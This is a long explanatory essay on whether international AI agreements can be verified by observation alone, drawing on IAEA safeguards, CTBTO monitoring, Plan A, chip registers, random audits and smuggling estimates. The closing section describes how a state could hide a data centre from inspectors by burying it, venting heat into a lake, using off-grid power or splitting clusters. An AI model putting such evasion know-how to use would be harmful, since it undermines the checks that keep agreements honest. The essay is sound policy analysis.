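# Automated verification of AI agreements: can an international body check compliance without governing?

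## What is narrow verification, and what is it meant to avoid?

In arms control, verification means establishing whether a party is keeping a promise, using evidence that the party cannot easily fake. Governments have used it for missiles, warships and nuclear material, and researchers now want to extend it to artificial intelligence. The United States, China or a wider group of states may one day agree to limit how fast or how far they develop AI, and none of them is likely to trust the others to comply without checks. The party being checked is called the prover, and the party that checks is called the verifier. In an agreement between rivals, each state is usually both.

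Under narrow verification, an international body, or the rival states themselves, would have the power to observe one defined activity, such as the training of very large AI systems, but no power to legislate, police or tax. Its supporters hope to avoid both an AI race that no state dares to leave and a world government strong enough to end that race by force.

### What there is to inspect

Companies build advanced AI models by running simple arithmetic on specialised chips, far more of it than an ordinary computer could do. Only a few firms design these chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them, as Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Their owners install them by the tens of thousands in data centres, which are industrial buildings with their own large power supplies and cooling systems.

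The work done there includes training, which produces or changes a model, and inference, which runs the finished model each time someone asks a chatbot a question. The AI company Anthropic has projected that the largest training runs will need five-gigawatt sites in 2028, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, while inference will spread over a network of data centres around the country.

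Compute is the processing these chips do. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations or chip-hours, and to add up different chips they convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A compute threshold is a rule that applies only to training runs above a stated number of operations, such as 10^26. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore occupy 30,000 H100s for a little over three months, which nobody would do by accident and which would be fairly hard to hide.

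Data and algorithms also matter to AI, but people can copy them or carry them out of a building on a drive. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, bases its proposals on chips because they are physical objects. A compute threshold is still a proxy for ability, since better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations.

### Four powers

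A case in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) helps to separate the powers an international body might have. The United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and to carry out such runs only under monitoring. Someone must then legislate, by choosing the threshold and updating it as the technology changes. Someone must observe, by collecting records of chip use and comparing them with the chips each state is known to own. When the two do not match, someone must judge whether the gap comes from a violation or a faulty meter. If it is a violation, someone must compel the offender to stop, by imposing sanctions, switching off chips, or using force.

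A narrow verifier only observes. In Daley's design, the two governments set the rule, and national law requires companies to keep tamper-evident records. The parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. A joint technical secretariat receives specified records, compares them with inventories and other monitoring, and asks for access when something looks wrong.

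Saying that something "looks wrong" already involves a little judgement, and the line between observing and judging is probably the hardest of these to hold. No instrument can settle how much doubt is acceptable. Daley recalls that in the test-ban talks of 1963, neither Washington's demand for seven on-site inspections a year nor Moscow's offer of three came from a seismologist.

The restriction to one activity matters as much as the restriction to one power. Few people would call a body narrow if it could observe anything it liked, even if it had no authority to legislate, judge or compel.

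### Why a limited authority looks unstable

Any national government holds all four powers. A limited world authority would hold only some of them, in a short, fixed list set by the states that founded it. A familiar objection is that such an authority will expand beyond those powers.

If the authority cannot make a large state stop breaking the rule, the rule lasts only as long as the large states support it. New START, the last binding framework for transparency about American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, as Rakotoarimanga records in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (2026). Inspectors can reveal a violation, but they cannot give states a reason to keep the agreement once technology, leaders and relative power have changed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, calls it a category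 error to expect otherwise.

If the authority can make the large state stop, it must be able to overpower the United States or China, and therefore anyone else. Even if its founding treaty gives it only three modest powers, no one outside it could enforce those limits.

The authority's mandate could also expand gradually, through extensions that could each be reasonable on their own. As chips and algorithms improve, smaller and smaller computers will be able to train a dangerous model, and an authority with a duty to prevent this would have reason to inspect smaller and smaller buildings. Alexander, who favours an agreement, concedes in Astral Codex Ten that halting this technical trend entirely could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of economic progress.

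Narrow verification is an attempt to avoid the dilemma by leaving enforcement to the states. The verifier reports what it found, and if the report is bad, the other side can resume its own programme or impose sanctions. The prospect of losing the deal keeps each party honest, so the verifier doesn't need an army. This doesn't fully answer Friedman's point, because the parties still have to keep preferring the deal to a race. The approach also assumes that a power to observe won't grow into a power to govern.

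### How much openness a deal can bear

States have rarely agreed to have their compliance checked. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model of two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other watches. The watching state must see enough to catch cheating, but the access that exposes cheating may also expose the other state's weaknesses. If it exposes too much, the watching state will do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that exploitation becomes the better choice. When no level of openness meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, even if both states would be better off with one.

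A simplified version fits on one line. Let *t* be the probability that monitoring catches a violation in time. Let *G* be what a state would gain by cheating, before any penalty, and *L* what it would lose if caught. Cheating does not pay when *tL* is at least *G*, so *t* must be at least *G/L*. Let *s* be the amount of secret information that leaks for each unit of detection, and *E* the largest leak at which the rival would still rather keep the deal than exploit it. Then *st* can be no more than *E*, and the two conditions together are

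*G/L ≤ t ≤ E/s*.

If *G* is 6 and *L* is 10, monitors must catch at least 60% of violations. If *E* is 0.4 and *s* is 1, the prover can tolerate a detection rate of no more than 40%, so the talks fail. If engineers then find a more selective method that leaks half as much, *s* falls to 0.5 and the upper limit rises to 80%. Any detection rate from 60% to 80% will now support an agreement, even though trust between the parties has not increased.

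Monitoring must also cost less than the parties save by not racing. Coe and Vaynman think it nearly always does, since inspectors are cheap compared with weapons and wars. The same may hold for AI. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's side puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps 0.1 to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre. Cheaper monitoring therefore widens the range of possible agreements mostly indirectly, by letting the parties cover more sites and afford the elaborate equipment that selectivity requires.

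History gives the inequality some support. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because a factory making airliners could soon switch to bombers, and checking would have required inspectors inside the factories. Britain resisted such inspections partly because it didn't want anyone to see how low its own stocks were. In the 1980s, American negotiators solved a similar problem with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman chose which cases to study, so the cases show that the trade-off can decide a negotiation, but not how often it does.

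AI data centres resemble both the warship and the aircraft factory. A large training cluster is conspicuous, but Daley points out that the same cluster may also serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who checks the training could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. *G* is also a problem, because the leader in AI would have little reason to sign an agreement if its lead turned out to bring a lasting monopoly.

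Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, found that improved sensors and data analysis do not always make arms control easier to achieve, because states weigh the harm that information can do as well as its benefits. The problem is worse with AI, because a tool that spots a forbidden training run in a stream of compliance data may also infer the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the data and analyze it later with better tools. In the terms above, *s* goes up. Daley concludes that a stronger monitor can make agreement harder, and asks for "filterability", meaning that the equipment itself should separate the fact about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to confirm what information left the site. He regards it as conjecture whether anyone can build such equipment for frontier AI and make it work against a hostile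 state.

### Who would do the inspecting

One arrangement is an international inspectorate whose staff answer to a treaty organisation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes its simplest form, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that declared chips do not leave. A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off altogether by telling each side only whether the other complies. Coe and Vaynman see two practical difficulties. A state may doubt that the inspectors are impartial enough to report what they find, or it may fear that its adversary has placed spies among them, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

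Rivals can also inspect each other directly. American auditors would enter Chinese data centres, and vice versa. Neither side then depends on a third party's honesty, but the auditors work for the government from which the secrets must be kept. Protecting those secrets therefore depends almost entirely on selective equipment.

Under a third arrangement, each state regulates its own companies, and other states check that the regulator does its job. This requires the least new authority. It also fits the view at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that the decisions with the most effect on AI risk will be made within the United States and China rather than between them. Its weakness is that a government may not want to catch its own leading company, so outsiders need evidence about the data centres as well as the regulator's paperwork.

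Plan A combines mutual inspection with national regulation. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues proposed it in *AI 2040* (July 2026), published for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In their scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, from 2030 to 2040. The two governments find nearly all AI chips, move them into licensed data centres open to each other's auditors, and require companies to publish their AI research. There is no single global regulator, but each side can disable the other's AI chips if it accepts losing its own, which *AI 2040* calls mutually assured compute destruction. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that a consortium of states also decides which new algorithms are too dangerous to use. Plan A relies on verification but goes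 well beyond the narrow kind, since its members also compel and legislate. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

### The hope and the worry

Alexander defends this hope in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. (He wrote some of Plan A's text, though he is not listed as an author.) He compares chip regulation to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and a database records each sale. Doctors and patients find this a nuisance, but it has not produced a police state. AI chips should be easier to regulate, because they come from fewer factories, owned by larger companies. An H100 costs about $40,000, too much to put in a phone, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10%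 of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. Alexander admits that regulation has real drawbacks, chiefly a ban on training new open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. But if he is right about the rest, states could end a dangerous race through ordinary industrial inspection, and the inspectors would have no more say over public life than pharmacy auditors do.

This hope is also technically plausible. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this view even though they assume that small data centres will be able to train large models together and that algorithms will improve quickly.

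The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A would place nearly all inference where governments could physically read it. Plan A also predicts that most of the economy will run on AI, so anyone with that access could read business plans, engineering work and an opposition candidate's strategy. The plan does include zero data retention, a rule that the operator of an AI service keeps no record of what users ask, but only for a small share of the world's AI compute. It also has an elaborate deterrent against leaving the deal, but the critique finds nothing comparable to stop a government from dropping the privacy rule and keeping everything else.

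One of Plan A's authors replied that the alternatives, with fewer AI companies and less public knowledge of what they do, would make surveillance even easier, and that the plan would work with much more private inference than it now allows. He agreed that the US and China might start with Plan A and move to a more authoritarian version, but thought the same was true of other plans. A commenter added that any plan that avoids concentrating power has an otherwise identical version that gives power to the people who carry it out, and that those people choose which version to follow.

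## What have arms inspectors achieved without powers of government?

The first American experts to study the control of nuclear weapons concluded that inspection would not be enough. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer; and three business executives. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) saw "no prospect of security" in treaties that outlawed the bomb and relied on inspection alone. They wanted an international authority to own the dangerous parts of the industry. Their report, which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, remains the most serious case against narrow verification.

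### Why the consultants wanted ownership

Their argument started from the fact that a country that mines uranium, enriches it and runs reactors for electricity has already done much of the work needed for a bomb. Inspectors who find these activities must then work out whether they are meant for electricity or weapons. If rival states all run such plants, each will suspect the others of cheating, which gives each a reason to cheat first.

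Barnard and colleagues also doubted that the inspectorate could be staffed. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pushing it as a gas through fine barriers, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. They thought talented engineers would not want a career of auditing and looking for bad faith. Without such engineers, the agency would fall behind the technology and could hardly search for factories that used principles unknown to its inspectors.

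The proposed Atomic Development Authority would avoid this by owning the uranium mines and running the reactors and separation plants itself, while nations kept the safer uses. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called the opening of a mine by anyone else a "red light". Inspectors would not have to guess at such a mine's purpose, because opening it would already be a violation. The plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

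As owner and operator, such an authority would have set many of the rules for a whole industry, a power well beyond observation. When Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations in June 1946, he added penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

Governments then tried roughly what the consultants had advised against. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while national governments and companies keep their reactors and enrichment plants. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s. Inspection is not the only reason, since alliances, cost and diplomatic pressure also held states back. Still, the consultants' "no prospect"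 looks too strong, though their more specific warnings have held up better.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. The operator then files a physical inventory listing, which gives the type, quantity, form and location of everything in a defined area, as Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains. Inspectors visit, count and weigh items, take samples, and compare the results with the declaration. The calculation underneath is ordinary bookkeeping:

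*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should end the year with 110 kg. If inspectors measure only 107 kg, they must decide whether the missing 3 kg reflects theft or measurement error. In large plants that process plutonium as liquid or powder, measurement error can be large enough to hide a theft. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb.

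Inspectors therefore supplement accounting with equipment that works between visits. Seals are loops of wire or optical fibre on containers or doors, designed to leave evidence if anyone opens them. Cameras photograph the routes that material would have to take. If the seals are intact and the pictures show nothing odd, inspectors can rely on their last measurement without repeating it, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. Where the state agrees, the equipment also sends encrypted data directly to the agency, so inspectors do not have to travel to collect it.

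These devices have replaced a great deal of labour. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, a little over two per location. People once thought a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, though the comparison is rough because most of these locations are simpler. Software now does some of the reading too. Krawec describes a database that gathers news, trade announcements and scientific articles twice a day and uses AI to rank them by relevance, though analysts still confirm or discard each entry by hand.

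IAEA inspectors only observe. States set the rules in the agreements they sign. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, judges whether a country has broken those rules and can report it to the UN Security Council. Only the Council has the authority to compel compliance. So the agency as a whole has the power to observe and a share of the power to judge.

### Correct accounts and a hidden programme

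Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in order. Iraq was meanwhile running a large secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors did not visit those buildings because their routine access was limited to agreed points in declared facilities. Iraq had also chosen electromagnetic separation, a method the Americans used in 1945 and most Western analysts had since dismissed as obsolete. This is close to the 1946 consultants' fear that inspectors would miss an unfamiliar method, although here the inspectors knew of the method and had dismissed it.

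The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council imposed much more intrusive inspections. Intelligence services later used those inspections for their own purposes.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol to close the gap. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit places outside the declared plants, usually with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The method has worked in Iran, where the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places it had visited in 2019 and 2020 (IAEA, 2025).

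The protocol is voluntary, and it takes years to yield a result. According to the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the agency has reached its "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning that all of their nuclear material is in peaceful use. It is still working on 63 others that have the protocol in force. The reform also widened the agency's remit beyond counting nuclear material to include questions about research and factories, because the narrower remit had failed. An AI verifier that missed a hidden data centre would probably face pressure to widen its remit too.

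The IAEA became better at detection but gained no power to enforce compliance. In 1992 its samples from North Korea contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy in time for other governments to act, but those governments' response was ineffective.

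### Iran and the withdrawal of consent

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal gave the IAEA unusually wide access, including cameras in workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras. Later visits could not fully fill the gap in the agency's records, because an inspector who counts today's centrifuges can't tell how many others a workshop made while nobody was recording.

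On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but the Israeli bombing campaign began that morning (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped all verification when the attacks began and had withdrawn every inspector for safety by the end of the month (IAEA, 2026).

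Iran let inspectors back to some undamaged sites. By February 2026, Newsday reported, they had visited each of these at least once, except for a power plant still under construction. Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In a letter to the IAEA (2026), it called normal safeguards "legally untenable" under attack and the threat of more. The agency had already warned that, without declarations and access, it could not rule out the diversion of declared material. Further strikes hit nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

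Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that by November 2026 inspectors had spent the latest quarter at only one site, the Bushehr power plant. Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, had been unaccounted for since the bombing of its nuclear sites. The IAEA did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Western governments accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

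Both sides have a point, and which is stronger hardly matters for the design of an inspectorate. Cameras and seals reduce the number of visits, but a state still has to admit the technicians who install them. A state that expects an attack also has reason to treat a full declaration as a list of targets. In Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, such a state will tolerate almost no openness just when its rivals most want to inspect it. AI data centres are large, fixed and easy to damage, so a government in a crisis could see a register of them the same way.

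### Monitoring from outside the border

The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban depends much less on the state under suspicion. Instruments in other countries can record the shaking from a large underground explosion thousands of kilometres away. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs sensors all over the world.

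The full system has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. Its 170 seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground, and its 11 hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans. Another 60 stations detect infrasound, which is too low for people to hear, and 80 collect radioactive particles, with some also sampling gases. By February 2026 the organisation had certified 307 of the 337 facilities. Software detects events in the data and estimates their location and size, and analysts review the results. Member states receive both the raw data and the analysis, according to the CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime*, so they don't have to rely on the secretariat's interpretation.

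North Korea has never signed the treaty, yet the network detected all six of its nuclear tests. The network was only 60% operational at the time of the first, in 2006. The CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* records that more than 20 seismic stations picked up that test, and that two weeks later a station 7,500 km away in Yellowknife, Canada, found traces of the radioactive gas xenon-133. The gas was important evidence because shock waves alone can show that an explosion occurred but can't rule out a large conventional one. In September 2017, 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection of the sixth test, and member states received the results of the first automatic analysis about an hour later (CTBTO, 2017).

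With more stations, the CTBTO could also locate tests more precisely. It placed the 2006 test within an area of 880 square kilometres and the 2009 test within 265.

Here machines do most of what a visiting inspector would do, and monitoring depends on the consent of the countries that host the stations. The organisation can only observe and pass data to governments, which decide whether to make accusations.

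The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty reliably detects explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty provides on-site inspections for smaller ones, but only once it enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection. The treaty text published by Justice Canada also requires verification in the "least intrusive manner possible".

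The organisation practises inspections anyway. In October 2026, about 250 experts gathered in Namibia with some 150 tonnes of equipment for a simulated inspection, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

### The dispute over Lop Nur

A dispute in 2026 showed why the lack of inspections matters. On 6 February a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis".

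The CTBTO (2026) responded the same day that its system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February another American official gave the exact minute and a magnitude of about 2.75. In a second statement that day, the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events in the area, 12 seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level. It could not determine their cause from this data. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that the signals came from the network's own station in Kazakhstan. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a wave pattern that could fit an explosion, but added that earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them. It could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

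The question stayed open because a muffled test at Lop Nur, China's old test site, could produce a signal that stations detect but nobody can identify. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report, which found that muffling a test in rock, known as decoupling, can reduce its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. But recordings of earlier tests at a known site may let the network detect explosions of a few tonnes or less there.

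Tests small enough to escape detection can still be useful to a weapons designer. According to the same National Academies report, tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety checks and simple low-yield bombs, and tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could improve more advanced designs. But the largest explosions, which matter most for new high-yield weapons, are the hardest to hide. A monitoring system's detection threshold is tolerable if the activity below it is much less dangerous than the activity above it.

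The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reported that the accusations were still unconfirmed in October and urged nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites. An inspection team might have settled the matter by drilling for radioactive debris. Without an inspection, each government could keep interpreting the same faint signal in its own way.

### The satellite agency that nobody launched

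States also check treaties with their own satellites, seismometers and listening posts, which diplomats call national technical means of verification. In their arms treaties of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's systems. This requires no inspectorate, but it favours countries that can afford the equipment. According to FAS's *Article IV*, some states in the test ban negotiations wanted to keep such evidence out of requests for on-site inspections, because they expected its owners to use it in a discriminatory way. They lost the argument, and the treaty recognises national technical means.

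In 1978, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency at the United Nations. A group of UN experts concluded in 1981 that the agency was technically feasible and could grow in stages, first interpreting pictures from other countries' satellites, then building its own ground stations to receive them, and finally launching its own satellites. The agency would only have observed. It wouldn't have needed the consent of the countries it photographed, since satellites may legally pass over any country.

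The proposed international satellite agency needed help from the two superpowers, which owned nearly all the satellites good enough for the work, and neither would support it. They could already watch each other, and the agency would have shown their forces to everyone else, ended their near-monopoly on high-quality pictures, and let other states question their claims about who was cheating. Much of the same imagery later became available from commercial satellites, and the IAEA now uses it. The proposal's failure weakens the hope that states will accept a body merely because its powers are small, since independent observation alone would have reduced the superpowers' power.

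### How far chips resemble uranium

AI chips share the property that made the 1946 plan conceivable. They come from a few factories, and phones and home computers are still poor substitutes for them. Like uranium, they also have peaceful and dangerous uses.

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, which can only be measured with some error in a processing plant. Chips are whole objects that can carry serial numbers, so a good register could in principle account for every one. Krawec, who maps 24 IAEA tools onto AI, proposes a confidential hardware inventory report as the counterpart of the nuclear listing, covering a data centre's chips, memory, networking and cooling. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one, and rates a public database of news, patents and chip shipments much higher because anyone could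 build it without permission.

Inspectors learn less from locating chips than from locating uranium. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons typically need around 90%, and enriching it further takes time and equipment that inspectors can look for. An operator can switch a cluster of chips from running an existing model to training a new one with a software command, and the hardware looks the same afterwards. Inspectors found uranium particles at Iranian sites long after the suspected work there, but a chip used in a forbidden training run carries no comparable trace. Chip inspectors would therefore have to collect evidence while the training was under way or make the operator preserve it.

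An AI inspectorate would also have less time than the IAEA, which aims to detect the diversion of bomb-ready material within about a month. A monthly check could catch a training run of 10^26 operations on 30,000 H100s well before it ended, but the same run would finish in under ten days on 300,000. The trained model would be a file that its owner could copy and hide, whereas inspectors who recover stolen plutonium can lock it up again. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability, while 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as it is today.

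The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, have never had to accept the full safeguards that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of members without nuclear weapons, though they voluntarily offer some civilian plants for inspection. An AI agreement would require the two strongest states to accept checks on their most valuable industry, so the IAEA's record with weaker countries is only modest evidence that they would agree.

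The consultants' "red light" may be more useful to AI verifiers than their plan for ownership. If an agreement required governments to register every large cluster, inspectors could report an unregistered one as a violation without determining what it was used for. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already works this way, since its non-nuclear members may build enrichment plants but must declare them. The rule would help only if someone could find the unregistered clusters. Inspectors found Iraq's accounts at Tuwaitha correct and still missed its undeclared nuclear work.

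## Can the world's AI chips be found and counted?

To avoid a repeat of Tuwaitha, AI inspectors would have to check what a state declares and look for what it leaves out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three tasks. Verifiers must check that declared uses of compute follow the rules, for instance that the model a company submits for a safety test is the one it trained. They must also check that known data centres have no unreported uses, and that nobody has hidden data centres or a large scattered collection of chips that could do the forbidden work.

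Checking declared uses means examining the computations. Finding unreported uses and hidden data centres depends on knowing how many chips exist, where they are and how each one's time is used. Baker and colleagues limit the task to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, so inspectors could ignore a university group with a few dozen.

### From the factory to the data centre

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than looking for suspicious buildings. A covert data centre may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so several small buildings may replace a large one. Chips are easier to track because fewer parties handle them. The verifier would use declarations and physical counts to establish where all the chips are at one moment, then keep track of every one, applying the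 IAEA's principle of continuity of knowledge to hardware.

Counting new chips can begin at the factory. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). An inspector there could record every working chip in a register, with its serial number, type and buyer. A dishonest factory would have to divert chips before they were registered. It could pass them off as defective, since the share of chips that fail testing varies from one silicon wafer to the next. If 72 of every 100 chips work and the factory reports 70, it has hidden nearly 3% of its working chips. Inspectors could make this harder by watching the tests, seeing the rejects destroyed and comparing output with deliveries of the specialised memory that AI chips need. They would also need the same access to China's own factories,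 where an American verifier would have most reason to be suspicious.

Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, chip factories, their customers and data centres would all register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. The buyer and seller would each keep a record of every sale, so inspectors would know to look where the two didn't match. Part of this already exists in American law. In January 2026, the Trump administration made some chip exports conditional on chipmakers checking their customers' identities, as banks do, and certifying how well those customers protect the chips from theft.

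Exporters can also search company filings for links to banned buyers and check whether a customer's stated purpose fits its actual business. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds these checks useful before a sale but no substitute for monitoring afterwards. A genuine cloud company could pass every check and sell the chips a month later.

Random audits are the answer to that. Inspectors pick serial numbers from the register and ask the owner to produce those chips. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips has gone missing, the probability that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip is

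*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*.

If 1.5% of the chips are missing, checking a sample of 200 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% are missing, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Both samples are a tiny fraction of a stock of millions. The inspectors have to choose the serial numbers themselves and see the chips before anyone can borrow replacements from another site. Owners must also hand over dead chips, because otherwise they could claim that any missing chip had broken. Location checks built into the chips may eventually replace some visits. However, Nvidia's current tool covers 100,000 chips and is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

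An audit of the register cannot find chips that were never entered in it, and many existing chips have owners who would rather not declare them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had still brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), written for a Georgetown University research centre, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone. That figure counts physical chips, so the two estimates are not directly comparable, but they indicate smuggling on a similar scale.

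*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade data and Chinese government and company records to trace how the chips probably reach China. Chinese universities acquire some of them, and others pass through Southeast Asia. The paper also traces the ownership of an importer that handled $4.6 billion of chips and was already under American scrutiny. An investigator outside government was able to find all this in documents, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a register, but the chips had already arrived by then.

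Smuggling on this scale doesn't prove that as many chips would escape the count under an agreement. Export controls work against the buyer's country, whereas China would be a party to the agreement, with its own officials keeping records and its own reasons to want the count to succeed. But a government planning to cheat could leave its smuggled chips out of the first declaration of its inventory, and no seller would have a record that contradicted it.

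### Looking for hidden data centres

Finding those chips would take evidence from outside the register. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to get evidence, grouped by how much cooperation they need. A state can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence without the suspect's permission. It needs permission to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Tracking chips' locations automatically, or having chips report unauthorised use, requires an agreement on how manufacturers design them.

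Commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a metre across, enough to show large cooling units and deliveries of equipment. Infrared cameras can detect the heat from a large cluster, since almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a cluster of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. An analyst who knew the power supply could roughly estimate the number of operations. Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

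A determined state could get round this by burying the data centre and pumping the heat into a lake, or by building inside a power station so that the electricity never crosses the public grid. Plan A examines a case in which China hides a programme under a hydroelectric dam, and concludes that the attempt would probably fail. Splitting the cluster may be simpler. Ten sites of 14 megawatts each would look much like ordinary factories from above, though communication between the chips would be slower.

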